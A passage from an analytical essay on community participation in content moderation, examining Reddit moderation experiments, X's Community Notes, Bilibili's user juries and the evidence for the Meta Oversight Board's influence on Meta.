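These two effects change the moderators' workload in opposite directions. Without the message, according to Pacific Standard, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. If a set of discussions attracted 1,000 newcomer comments without the message, moderators would allow 525 and remove 475. With the message, the same discussions would attract about 1,700, and moderators would allow about 1,035 and remove 665. Moderators would accept almost twice as many newcomer comments but also remove 40% more. In an earlier analysis of the trial, Matias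 (2016) found a similar increase, 36%, in removals across all comments in ordinary discussions.

That analysis also included 24 question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists. These sessions used a different, longer message, which seemed to have the opposite effect and reduce newcomer comments by about 65%. The message invited academics to display their credentials and may have made other people feel unwelcome. Matias had not planned this comparison, and 24 sessions is a small sample. Still, a community that copied the practice without testing it could lose participants.

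The trial could not show whether individuals behaved better or the message attracted different people, because the software recorded only people who commented. The trial also counted all removals together, so the 8-point gain does not measure harassment specifically. It did not compare groups of speakers either. If moderators wrongly removed more comments from people who write in a dialect, for example, the trial would have counted those comments as rule-breaking.

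Wagner, Kübler and colleagues (2021), in *Reimagining Content Moderation and Safeguarding Fundamental Rights*, argue from earlier research that people are more likely to follow rules that their community helped to write. The r/science trial did not test this, because every discussion had the same rules and moderators. It shows that people follow rules more often when they see them. To test the effect of authorship, researchers could have members, moderators and Reddit agree on the wording of the rules, post identical rules in every discussion, and randomly vary which of the three the message truthfully credits.

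### Fact-checking in r/worldnews

The moderators of r/worldnews, a news community with about 14 million subscribers, told Matias they wanted readers to fact-check sensational tabloid stories but feared that the extra activity would lead Reddit's ranking algorithm to promote the stories. The experiment compared posts with no message, posts with a message encouraging fact-checking, and posts with a message encouraging readers to both fact-check and vote down unreliable articles.

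Both messages roughly doubled the number of comments that contained links. Nieman Lab (2017) gives increases of 201% and 203%, but these appear to be ratios of about 2.01 and 2.03. The fact-checking message also reduced the posts' scores, which influence their ranking, to 49.1% of the scores of posts without a message. The message that also asked for downvotes had no statistically significant effect on scores.

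The fear was unfounded in this community, and the more aggressive message worked less well. The moderators suggested that fact-checking gave readers something constructive to do about sources they despised. Other readers may have voted stories up out of spite when told to vote them down. These explanations came after the result, and the experiment did not test them.

The moderators' knowledge mattered because they noticed a possible side effect that an outsider might have missed. The intervention changed how far posts spread without removing any. The trial did not measure whether readers thought the intervention was fair, or whether it affected stories about some groups more than others.

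### Whom the moderators represent

Moderators are self-selected volunteers, and the people whose posts they remove usually have no vote. Matias interviewed and observed Reddit moderators and found three competing descriptions of their role. Moderators complained to companies about unpaid labour and described their work to themselves as civic participation, while members unhappy with them complained of oligarchy.

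Some subreddits consist largely of affected people. A community for gay men could, within Reddit's rules, write an exception for quoted slurs and appoint moderators who understand it. The man with the screenshot would then have a good chance of keeping his post there. In a general news community, a team with no gay moderators might review the same post.

The people who suffer most from abuse may stay silent even where everyone can take part. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) recruited 520 Americans to discuss politics in six private subreddits for four weeks. People who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were the most likely to post nothing, although the same perceptions also predicted heavy posting among some users. This link is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the communities' moderation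 and payments but not people's perceptions. It still suggests that a user vote could easily miss people whom abuse has driven into silence.

Reddit's own actions also limit what moderators choose to regulate. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a descriptive study of subreddit rules from 2011 to 2023, found that after Reddit began enforcing certain rules itself in 2020, communities copied those rules from one another less and turned instead to rules about civility, where they still had discretion. Policies spread mainly between communities that covered similar topics or shared moderators. A good rule from a small community of affected people may therefore not reach large general communities unless the two share moderators.

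### How Community Notes chooses a note

On X, users add context to misleading posts but do not vote on removing them. A contributor writes a short note, usually with a source, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the note passes, everyone sees it under the post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes the first four years of the system, which began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch.

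To join Community Notes, people need a verified phone number, at least six months' activity on X and a clean record. They begin by rating other people's notes and can write their own once their score reaches 5. The score rises when their rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it does not. This keeps careless raters from writing notes, but it probably also delays people whose honest judgments often differ from the consensus.

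The pilot version showed the notes that got the most helpful ratings, so a large political camp could promote its own. X replaced this rule with a "bridging" algorithm, which places contributors on a spectrum based on their past ratings, with people who tend to agree close together. A new note appears only if enough people from opposite sides of the spectrum rate it helpful, however popular it is with one side.

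Suppose camp A supplies 80% of the raters and camp B the other 20%.

| | Camp A: rated helpful | Camp B: rated helpful | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Note 2 | 70% | 60% | 68% |

Note 1 would win a simple vote. The bridging algorithm would prefer Note 2. A simplified version of the calculation treats each rating as the sum of two parts:

rating = general helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

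If camp A is at −1 on the spectrum and camp B is at +1, the ratings for Note 1 fit a general helpfulness of 0.50 and a slant of −0.40. The ratings for Note 2 fit a general helpfulness of 0.65 and a slant of −0.05. The software ignores the part of a note's popularity that comes from its slant, so Note 2 scores higher.

As with the consensus rule behind the 2023 public constitution, a small minority counts as a separate side only if its members' ratings differ from other users'. If the two main sides share a false belief about that minority, a note correcting it may fail even if every member of the minority finds it helpful.

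### How many notes appear, and when

By January 2025, 227,702 contributors had written 1,614,743 notes on about a million posts. Only 8.3% of the notes appeared publicly, while 87.7% still needed more ratings. Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% ever displayed one. Notes took an average of 26 hours to appear.

These figures do not mean that the system failed 92% of the time, because several notes may compete over one post, some are wrong, and many are written only to argue that a post needs no note. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed users 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election.

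More effort by contributors does not always help. The post with the most notes (90) was Donald Trump's mugshot, captioned "Election Interference", and none of its notes had passed by the time of the study. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that competing notes may split raters' attention. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, a small proportion of biased raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that accurate notes on polarising subjects are less likely to pass, as one would expect when passing requires agreement between opponents.

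Language models could write notes faster. De and colleagues had a model read all the existing notes on a post and write a new one, and contributors rated the model's notes as more helpful than the best human notes. Another proposal would have both people and models write notes but only people rate them. This could improve the notes, but if the main shortage is of raters from different sides, writing more notes will not necessarily get more published.

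### Effects on the spread of misleading posts

The strongest evidence on spread comes from randomised tests by Wojcik and colleagues, which Mohammadi and colleagues review. Users who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post than users who did not.

In a quasi-experimental study of posts on X, Renault and colleagues found that reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, and replies and quotes fell by over 30%. The timing of the notes was not random, so some of the drop could have other causes, such as waning interest. Other quasi-experimental studies also found that posts spread less after a note appeared, particularly posts with pictures or video.

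In Renault and colleagues' data, the average note took 15 hours to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that halves the remaining reposts prevents about 10% of the total. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, so the reduction across all such posts would be a little over 1% if every post drew the same number of reposts. This estimate is rough and includes posts that did not deserve a note, but it shows how a system can have a large effect on the people who see its decisions and a small effect on the overall spread of falsehoods.

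Drolsbach and Pröllochs estimated that misleading posts with notes received 36.85% fewer reposts than posts that were not misleading. This descriptive comparison doesn't measure the effect of notes, because the two sets of posts differ in much more than whether they have a note.

Another weakness is that notes are slower than less formal participation. Zhang and colleagues found that 99.3% of misleading posts received a reply debunking them within two hours, while notes took about 24 hours on average. Replies have no official status and readers may never see them, but ordinary users evidently spot falsehoods long before the formal process produces a decision.

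Users generally prefer notes to labels that only call a post false, because notes give an explanation. But one study found 13.2% more anger and 16.0% more moral outrage in replies after a note appeared. Repliers may have been angry at the post's author for misleading people or at the note itself, so the increase does not show whether they accepted the correction.

### Who contributes, and whose posts get notes

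Participation is very uneven. One account, apparently automated, wrote 33,186 notes about cryptocurrency scams and fake accounts, or 2% of the total. A small group of contributors also supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings. The notes are in 103 languages, but only about 16% of contributors wrote in more than one, so the system consists partly of separate language communities. The smaller communities may have too few raters on each side to approve many notes.

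Political loyalties affect the ratings. In the pilot, Allen and colleagues found that contributors were more likely to judge posts by political opponents negatively and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Partisanship often predicted these judgments better than the content did. Partisanship also motivates people to contribute. In a 2025 study by Martel and colleagues, contributors with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others, with no notable drop in quality.

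Early notes were mostly on posts by users who seemed to lean liberal. Later, as more people joined, posts by Republicans became more likely to receive notes. This pattern alone cannot show bias in either direction, because even a fair system would give Republicans more notes if they posted more misleading claims. To measure errors by group, researchers would need a sample of posts from each party, an independent judgment of which posts were misleading, and counts of missing and mistaken notes.

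Several studies have compared notes with the judgments of professional fact-checkers and found substantial agreement. But none of the many studies that Mohammadi and colleagues review compares how often notes about different ethnic, religious or sexual minorities are missing or mistaken. Contributors also do not have to say whether a post concerns them, so nobody knows how often the targets of a false claim help to correct it.

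The emphasis on sources may put some of those people at a disadvantage. Nearly 80% of English-language notes contain a link, and adding a source more than doubles the odds of success, but a person may know from experience that a phrase is a threat and have no article to cite. Global Network Initiative's *Exploring Human Rights Due Diligence in Community Moderation Models* (2025) summarizes a discussion among companies and human rights groups, in which participants made a similar point about community moderation in general. They said that rules that rely on written sources or formal expertise can exclude other kinds of knowledge, and that a community's dominant norms can silence its minorities.

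### How taking part affects the volunteers

In the first of two quasi-experimental studies summarised in Delve's *Should users be moderators?*, Borwankar, Zheng and Kannan compared people's own posts before and after they joined Birdwatch. After joining, people wrote better and less inflammatory posts, with less of the extreme language that often accompanies misinformation. But they became less active and avoided controversial topics, partly because other users could see who they were and might retaliate.

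Twitter then let contributors work under a separate, anonymous identity. The second study found that contributors became more willing to discuss controversial topics and kept a neutral tone. This result is somewhat easier to interpret because Twitter changed the policy for everyone. People chose when to join Birdwatch, so they may already have been changing their habits. Other events around the time of the policy change could still explain part of the difference.

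Neither study measured moderation errors or whether the public accepted the notes, but they show that the risks of taking part affect what volunteers are willing to discuss. The risk of exposure is presumably greater for people who already receive threats because of their identity, so involving them may require anonymity. Anonymity also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they are involved.

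### Meta's plan for Latin America

Borwankar also doubts that a system built around American politics will work as well elsewhere. The United States has two main parties, while India has six national ones, and it is unclear how the software would identify a balanced set of raters there. This became a practical question when Meta decided to extend its own version of community notes beyond the United States.

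In an advisory opinion earlier in 2026, the Oversight Board said that notes could inform debates and support free expression, but that in some countries they could contribute to real-world harm. It was concerned about repressive governments, divisions that fuel political violence, large disinformation networks, high-risk elections, and continuing crises and conflicts. These concerns are plausible given how notes work, since an organised network could supply raters who pretend to disagree with one another, and people under a repressive government might be afraid to correct its claims.

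Meta then announced that it would test notes in 16 Latin American countries. In its *Statement on Meta's Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), dated 10 September, the Oversight Board said that the risk factors "certainly exist" in some of these countries. The Board's co-chairs credited Meta with following the advice to test carefully and monitor the results before expanding. But Meta had not yet given them the first report they had requested, which was to explain how it would decide whether to move from a test to a full launch in each country and what it would do to reduce risk. They also asked that, before any expansion, Meta publish evidence on how notes had performed in the United States and give researchers access to the data.

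Meta had not necessarily rejected the Board's advice, because the criteria concern the step after testing. Still, there is good reason to set them before testing. A company that sees the results first can choose criteria that the test has already met. A test can also cause some of the harm that the criteria are meant to prevent, particularly during an election.

It is hard to tell how much the opinion changed. The Board recommended careful testing, but companies often test new features in a few places before a wider launch. A plan from before the opinion would show whether Meta had intended to skip this step. The missing report is clearer evidence, since Meta had not implemented the Board's request for it by that date.

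The Board also urged Meta not to treat notes as a replacement for professional fact-checking, which Meta mentioned phasing out in its announcement. Evidence from X supports the Board's advice. About one note in twenty explicitly cites a fact-checking source, and the proportion is higher on sensitive topics. Without fact-checkers, volunteers would lose some of the material they use to persuade people who disagree with them.

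A board of experts wrote the opinion, and self-selected users will write the notes. Neither process guarantees a role for the people most likely to suffer from a false rumour, such as a minority accused of a crime during political violence. Even the 15-hour delay that Renault and colleagues measured on X could be too long for them.

### Bilibili's user juries

Users of Bilibili, a Chinese video site with over 300 million active users, can send comments that float across the video as it plays. In 2017, Bilibili set up a Disciplinary Committee of volunteers who judge comments that may break the rules. The committee is a working example of the user juries that people rated in surveys. Weibo, Douyin and several other Chinese platforms have adopted similar systems.

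For *Shifting platform governance* (2025), Shang joined the committee and judged 242 cases over eight months between 2020 and 2023. Applicants need a record of activity, a clean history and a verified real name. Membership lasts a month. To stay on, members must be active on at least ten days and handle at least 50 cases. Some cases come from user reports that the company's own reviewers lack the capacity or expertise to handle, and software picks others at random from popular videos.

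About 300 members vote on each case. They can watch the video, check the rules, and read other members' votes and comments before voting. The majority wins, and members who object can email the company. Shang considers this more transparent than ordinary moderation, and with reason, since few users of other platforms see how reviewers reached a decision.

The company and the state decide what the volunteers may judge. Bilibili writes the rules, which give priority to national interests and security, and Chinese law makes the company responsible for what users post. Of Shang's 242 cases, 198 concerned entertainment or everyday subjects such as pets and food. Cases about domestic politics, gender or race rarely reach the committee. If the company treats sexuality as equally sensitive, a dispute over a quoted anti-gay slur would probably not reach it either. On Arnstein's ladder, the volunteers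 have something like delegated power over minor cases, but no power over the rules or which cases they judge.

Large juries also make it hard for a minority to win. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the members, and all of them want a comment removed, as do 40% of the other members. Overall support for removal is then 46%. If members vote independently, a majority of five randomly chosen members would remove the comment about 43% of the time, while a majority of 300 would do so only about 7% of the time. The larger jury decides more consistently, but it does so by siding with the majority more often. Real votes are not fully independent, because members can see how others have voted and why. This could strengthen an early majority or help a minority persuade it.

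The committee does not match cases to members' knowledge. On average, only about 26% of the members judging one of Shang's cases usually watched that kind of video. Someone who doesn't know a particular game or its fans may mistake a friendly joke for an insult. Bilibili does not specifically select members from the group that a comment targets, and Shang had no data on how many members belonged to it.

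Shang argues that the system's goal is to reach decisions that most users will accept, and that these decisions may not treat minorities justly. She did not survey users, so her study does not show whether they accept the decisions. She also had no independent set of correct answers, so she could not count false positives and false negatives for the site as a whole or for any group. Such errors would matter beyond the individual cases because Bilibili uses the verdicts to improve the software that detects violations.

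## Meta's Oversight Board: from public comments to measured changes

Members of Bilibili's committee only judge cases, while members of Meta's Oversight Board also give non-binding advice on the rules. The Board's members are experts, including former judges, law professors and journalists, and the public takes part mainly by sending them comments.

A public comment has to pass several stages before it affects anyone else's posts. It must influence the Board's decision on a case, or the reasons for it. The Board must then turn the comment's point into a general recommendation, Meta must implement it, and the change must alter how the moderation system treats posts. Most published evidence covers only one of these stages, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the next.

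### What binds Meta

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a post that Meta took down or left up. Meta can also refer cases. *Comportamento Judicial e o Facebook Oversight Board* (da Silva, 2025), a student research project in São Paulo, examines the steps that follow. The Board publishes a description of each case it selects and usually accepts comments for 14 days. A panel of five members then considers the post, Meta's rules, the comments and any information from Meta or the user, and decides by majority. The full Board reviews the decision before publication.

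| What the Board issues | What it covers | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Case decision | Whether one post stays up | Carry it out, unless that would break local law |
| The same decision, applied to identical posts in a parallel context | Copies of the post elsewhere | Act where Meta finds this technically and operationally feasible |
| Recommendation | Rules, enforcement or transparency | Reply publicly within 60 days |
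| Policy advisory opinion | A wider question of policy | Reply publicly to its recommendations within 60 days |

Even the Board's binding decisions depend on Meta choosing to comply. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, notes that the Board's charter provides no way to enforce them. The Board says that Meta has complied so far.

Binding decisions reach very few people. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), users sent the Board 558,235 appeals in 2024 and it issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. The rule on identical posts could extend those decisions to more people, but when Douek wrote, neither Meta nor the Board had published figures on how widely Meta applied it. So if the Board ruled in favour of the man with the screenshot of a slur, other people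 who quote slurs would benefit mainly through the Board's recommendations, which Meta may decline.

The Board's remit is also limited. Douek lists accounts, advertising, groups and the amplification of posts among the matters it could not review. The remit has since widened a little. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the Board has taken up its first review of how Meta disables accounts, as well as the opinion on Community Notes.

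### Do comments influence decisions?

Da Silva collected 118 decisions from October 2020 to April 2025. Of these, 65 had drawn at least one public comment, and 30 mentioned comments in their text. Many of the 53 without comments were probably summary decisions, which follow a shorter procedure for cases in which Meta reverses itself once the Board asks about a post.

A few cases attracted most of the comments. The suspension of Donald Trump's accounts drew 9,666, and a case about the slogan "From the river to the sea" drew 2,412. More than half of the cases with any comments had between 6 and 20. Commenters are self-selected, and Douek reports that most comments come from wealthier and English-speaking regions.

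To see whether decisions followed the comments, da Silva had GPT-4 sort the comments by whether they wanted the post kept or removed. In a test on 41 items, GPT-4 matched human judgment about 90% of the time. Only 22 cases had enough clear positions to analyse. The table shows case counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Board kept the post | Board removed the post |
|---|---|---|
| Most comments wanted it kept | 12 | 3 |
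| Most comments wanted it removed | 5 | 2 |

The Board agreed with the majority of commenters in 14 of the 22 cases (63.6%), but this is weak evidence that the comments influenced its decisions. The Board kept 17 of the 22 posts, and a Board that ignored comments but kept posts this often would still have agreed with commenters about 60% of the time.

Da Silva also looked at whether the share of comments in favour of keeping a post correlated with the Board's decision. The correlation was 0.33 (p = 0.136). If comments and decisions were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance in about 14% of samples this size, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

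With only 22 cases, a non-significant result is poor evidence that comments have no effect. Da Silva estimates that a study of this size would detect a real correlation of 0.33 only 27–32% of the time. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.1 to 0.66, a range that includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Detecting a correlation of 0.33 80% of the time would take around 70 classifiable cases, but only 65 cases had drawn any comments. Da Silva interprets the weak relationship as a sign that the Board is relatively independent of public opinion, but the data cannot establish that either.

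Even in a bigger sample, agreement between commenters and Board members would not be enough to establish influence, because both may be reacting to the same features of a post. Comments can also affect the Board's work without changing the verdict, which Da Silva's comparison would miss. For example, a gay rights group might explain to the Board that reviewers often mistake quoted insults for attacks. The Board might have restored the man's screenshot anyway, but the comment could lead it to add a recommendation about quoted slurs.

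In *Platforming the People's Perspectives*, a Stanford honours thesis, Lee (2023) found no observable relationship between the level of comment engagement, whether from everyone or from civil society groups alone, and the effectiveness of the Board's recommendations. Yet the Board members, staff and civil society representatives Lee interviewed said that comments helped the Board make better-informed decisions.

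These findings are compatible. The Board may learn more from one comment that explains a slang word than from a thousand that demand the same outcome, and what happens to a recommendation depends on Meta as well as the Board. The interviews are still weak evidence of influence, since people who run a comment process or spend time on it have reasons to think it worthwhile. But Lee's interviewees also criticized the process, and people inside and outside the Board agreed that it needed to make taking part easier.

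The clearest example of public comments influencing the Board is a pair of cases about gender identity and Meta's rules on nudity. Many trans and non-binary people commented, and Douek reports that the Board found their evidence of the rules' unequal impact persuasive. The Board explained in more detail than it had before how the comments affected its deliberations, and it recommended that Meta reform the rules. It might have made the same recommendation without the comments, because it also commissions research and sometimes holds round tables with advocacy groups, and could have learned the same thing from them.

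Douek regards these cases as exceptions. In most decisions the Board only summarised the comments in general terms, and in the Trump case it thanked people for thoughtful comments without saying whether any had changed its mind. The process would be much easier to judge if each decision briefly stated what the Board learned from comments and which arguments it rejected.

### From one post to a general problem

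The Board chooses its cases, so they do not show how Meta's errors are distributed across different groups. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, examined 147 decisions and found that 80 concerned only the Global South and 45 only the Global North, although most appeals come from the North. In the 72 cases with a full review and a clear outcome, the Board overturned Meta's decision in 64% of those where the content was in English and 73% of those where it was not. The difference was not statistically significant.

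This suggests the Board treats the cases it selects fairly evenly across languages, although about half of the 147 decisions did not state a language and Chala counted them as English. It is weak evidence about Meta's own moderation, because Meta could make far more mistakes in Arabic than in English and the Board could still overturn the same share of the Arabic and English cases it picked.

The Board can identify a mistake in a single case, but it needs Meta's data to work out how often Meta makes mistakes with a group's posts, and it has found that data hard to obtain. In 2021 Meta removed a picture of Indigenous art that referred to the unmarked graves of children at a Canadian residential school. Its software flagged the post as possible hate speech, and a human reviewer agreed. The Board found that the post was plainly counter-speech, which Meta's rules allow. It then recommended that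 Meta measure how accurately it applied its exceptions for posts that condemn abuse, raise awareness or reclaim a slur, and whether accuracy varied with the reviewer's location.

This is close to the test the man with the screenshot would want. *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's response. The company said it had no ready sample of posts covered by these exceptions, because its systems do not label permitted content, and that experts would have to build one by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, Meta sent the Board its precision figure for hate speech as a whole, which it described as "consistently very high".

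Like Meta's other precision figures, this one is an average, so it can be high even when the errors mostly affect a small group. For example, it would be 98% if Meta had correctly removed 9,800 posts and wrongly removed 200 that quoted a slur in protest. Shiffman and colleagues, who work for the Board, conclude that Meta declined to study a small community because the work would have taken resources from supposedly higher priorities. Meta restored the artist's post, but nobody outside the company learned how often it makes the same mistake with other Indigenous users.

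### How many recommendations Meta has implemented

The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years published in December 2025, states that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. In its annual report a few months earlier, the Board gave a figure of 74% of 317 recommendations, which included those Meta had implemented, those still in progress, and those Meta described as work it already did. The 75% appears to be an update of this broader measure, and if so, it overstates how many recommendations Meta has implemented.

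Shiffman and colleagues published a stricter breakdown of the 242 recommendations the Board had issued by December 2023. They counted a recommendation as closed once Meta had finished implementing it or declined it.

| Status in December 2023 | Share of all recommendations | Share of closed recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 17% | 26% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 10% | 15% |
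| Meta reports progress | 33% | Not closed |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without proof | 19% | 29% |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 5% | 7% |
| Meta declined, ignored or substantially changed the request | 15% | 23% |
| Meta has not yet replied | 1% | Not closed |

The result depends heavily on the definition. The annual report's definition would count the first four rows, which add up to 79% for December 2023. Counting only what published information could confirm gives 41% of closed recommendations, or 27% of all recommendations. Full implementation alone was 17% of the total.

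The strict figures may understate what Meta has done, because it can make a change without publishing proof. They also date from 2023, and the Board reported in 2025 that the verified share was still rising. Meta has carried out some recommendations years after the Board made them. In January 2021 the Board asked Meta to align the rules for Facebook and Instagram. This was still only a plan at the end of 2023, but the Board now lists unified rules among the changes Meta made in 2024 or early 2025.

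The Board and Meta have also disagreed about what a recommendation meant. In an early case, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Meta responded by describing its work against COVID misinformation. The Board now states with each recommendation what evidence would show that Meta had implemented it, which makes it harder for Meta to respond to an easier request than the one the Board made.

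Of the recommendations that Meta had verifiably implemented in full or in part, 51% were changes to written rules, which are the easiest to verify, and 29% were changes to enforcement. Enforcement accounted for 47% of the recommendations still in progress. The record of verified implementation is therefore better evidence about policy than about errors, which depend more on reviewers and classifiers.

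Douek goes further, arguing that even if Meta did everything the Board asked, this would only show the Board's effect on Meta, and users might be no better off. Many of the recommendations ask for clearer rules, fuller explanations or more chances to appeal. Douek thinks the Board should test whether such measures help, since they take money and attention that Meta could use elsewhere.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to let users explain in an appeal that their post condemned, mocked or raised awareness of hate speech. Meta added this option in late 2023. In February 2024, it received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and 80% of the users who appealed gave an explanation.

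That is a large response, but it shows only that people used the form. Douek cites an earlier statement by Meta that 2% of the information users supplied with their appeals was useful. To find out whether the form corrects mistakes, Meta could offer it to a random half of users and have independent reviewers check the results in both halves. An increase in restored posts would not be enough to show this, because reviewers might also come to believe people who falsely claimed to be condemning a slur.

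### The Iranian protest slogan

The Board has published a few figures on how its recommendations changed what appears on Meta's platforms. One concerns "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan directed at Iran's Supreme Leader. It literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters have used it to mean "down with Khamenei". In January 2023, after receiving 162 public comments on the case, the Board overturned the removal of a Facebook post that used the phrase. It recommended that Meta tell reviewers to allow the phrase in the context of the protests, and that it undo the penalties it had imposed.

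Meta said that it had complied but supplied no data, so the Board's staff used CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public content, to look for restored posts. They compared two collections of posts from the same three months of 2022. A consultancy had made one in October 2022, and the staff made the other after Meta reported the change. They assumed that Meta had restored any post that appeared only in the later collection. Since both collections covered the same dates, a higher number of posts in the later one could not simply mean that more people had started using the slogan.

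The Board reports a 29% rise in Instagram posts containing the phrase, but the counts that Shiffman and colleagues give do not produce that figure. The first collection had 94 Instagram posts. The staff discarded ten because their accounts no longer appeared in the second collection, leaving 84. The second collection had 102, a rise of only 18 posts, or 21%. If the ten discarded posts are included, the rise is 9%.

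The Facebook collections, which had about 500 posts each, showed no statistically significant change. Shiffman and colleagues report this and warn that they cannot confidently attribute the Instagram increase to restored posts. In its five-year review, the Board says Meta's change "led to" the increase and omits the Facebook result.

The comparison also lacked a control group. Posts can reappear for reasons other than the new guidance, such as a user making a private account public again. To account for this, the staff could have checked how many posts with other protest slogans, which the guidance did not cover, reappeared between the two collections.

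Calculating Meta's error rate would require knowing how many harmless posts contained the slogan and what share of them Meta removed, before and after the change. It would also require counting the genuine threats that reviewers now leave up because they contain the same words. A rise in posts would not provide these figures, even if it were measured with good controls.

### "Shaheed"

The second figure concerns "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that used the word for people the company had designated as dangerous, such as terrorists, because it assumed the word was always praise. The word led to more removals under Meta's rules than any other. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the Board pointed out that people also use it when reporting or discussing a death, and recommended removing such posts only if they praised the person or showed signs of violence.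 Meta adopted most of the advice and ended the blanket ban.

The Board's data team then counted posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. The sample of 31,498 posts is much larger than the Iranian one, but differences in the news between the two periods could have affected the result. In late September 2024, between the periods, Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, whose supporters had strong reason to use the word. A change in how Meta ranks posts could also have pushed more of them over the 50,000-view threshold.

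A control group would help here too. Researchers could count widely viewed Arabic posts that reported the same deaths in words Meta had never restricted. If those posts rose by 15% over the same months, the rule change would account for only about a 4% rise in posts with "shaheed". If they did not rise, the Board's estimate would be much more convincing.

The number of visible posts can also grow while the error rate stays the same. Suppose people write 1,000 harmless posts with the word and Meta removes 200, leaving 800. Later they write 1,200 and Meta removes 240, leaving 960. The number of visible posts has risen by 20%, but in both periods Meta wrongly removed one harmless post in five. A rise in visible posts may also include posts praising terrorists that Meta failed to remove, although its rules still forbid them.

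The change still matters because Meta replaced a rule that treated many harmless posts as praise for terrorism, and the narrower rule should lead to fewer wrongful removals. But the figure doesn't measure how many fewer, or whether Arabic speakers now face the same risk of wrongful removal as everyone else.

### Breast cancer posts

The third case began in October 2020, when Meta's software removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about the signs of breast cancer. The rules allowed the post, but the nudity classifier had failed to detect the text on the image that explained its purpose. The Board recommended that Meta improve its detection of such text.

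Meta improved the classifier and added a new one to recognise health content. It reported that over about a month in 2023, the new classifier sent to human review 1,000 posts related to breast cancer that its systems would otherwise have removed automatically. The improvements to text detection sent another 2,500 posts to review.

In one way this is better evidence than a rise in posts, because Meta counted the posts that the new software had treated differently. But Meta did not say how it knew what the old software would have done. The clearest test would keep the old software running on a random sample of posts as a control group and have experts judge the removals in both groups. Even that test would not show whether Meta would have improved the software without the Board.

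Human reviewers can still remove the posts sent to them. If they kept 90% of the 1,000 posts, the new classifier saved 900 in a month, compared with 200 if they kept 20%. Meta did not say what share reviewers kept. It also could not tell the Board how many breast cancer posts it had removed in total, even for Brazil or in Portuguese, so the 1,000 posts might be nearly all of the mistakes of this kind or a small fraction of them. The Board has since taken up further wrongful removals of breast cancer posts, so the problem persists.

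The Board's strongest figure concerns delays in cross-check, a programme under which Meta gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra checks before removing them. Because of backlogs, posts that broke the rules could stay up for weeks or months. After the Board made 32 recommendations about the programme, Meta reported that resolution time for 90% of the tasks in the review queues had fallen by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

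This change had no control group either, but ordinary fluctuations rarely produce a 96% fall in half a year. The figure also measures the delay the Board had criticised, and shorter delays reduce the harm from posts that should come down. The Board may not deserve all the credit, since a whistleblower had already exposed the programme and embarrassed Meta. For cross-check and the three cases about words and images, the Board credits its own recommendations and does not trace the change to any public comment.

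### The Board's claim to legitimacy

The Board bases its authority on independence, expertise and public reasoning. It has its own leadership, and its members serve fixed terms. Meta has put at least $310 million into a trust for the Board and cannot withdraw it. The Board argues that a diverse group of experts who apply international human rights law, hear from the public and publish their reasons will decide more consistently than executives working in private. It acknowledges that it depends on Meta for information and never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

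Douek, a law professor at Stanford, accepts more of this than the article's title suggests. Douek thinks the Board has acted independently, revealed a good deal about how Meta works, and won reforms that civil society groups had sought for years. But Douek also thinks the Board has gained respect largely by looking like a court, and that people pay too little attention to what it achieves.

The Board's position partly explains this. Meta could start ignoring its advice at any time, and public support for the Board is the main deterrent. The Board therefore has to appear tough on Meta, but not so tough that Meta walks away. One member admitted fearing that "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely". Douek compares the Board to courts in authoritarian states, which may have real independence in a narrow field and lend the regime legitimacy because of it.

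Douek argues that these incentives lead the Board to avoid the hardest questions and favour recommendations about procedure, which offend few people and are easy to count. Some of the criticism is out of date. Douek complained that the Board had issued only 45 decisions in its first three years, but it issued 65 in 2024 alone, nearly half of them summary decisions. It has also begun to publish figures on effects as well as implementation. The weaknesses of the Iranian and "shaheed" figures suggest that Douek's main complaint still stands, though the Board cannot report error rates that Meta withholds.

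Brenda Dvoskin, another legal scholar, questions the Board's reliance on human rights law. According to da Silva's summary of Dvoskin's 2023 article *Expertise and Participation in the Facebook Oversight Board*, Board members present their decisions as technical applications of universal principles. But states developed those principles to restrain governments, and the principles do not settle how a company should treat a joke or a reclaimed slur seen by people in a hundred countries. The members must therefore make political choices, and calling these choices expert interpretation makes them harder for others to contest. Douek makes much the same point.

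The Board replies that human rights law gives it a widely recognised framework that it can apply everywhere, and that adapting this framework to companies takes "interpretation and imagination". This is a fair defence against the charge that its decisions are arbitrary. It does not fully answer Dvoskin, because several interpretations may be reasonable and someone must still be given the authority to choose between them.

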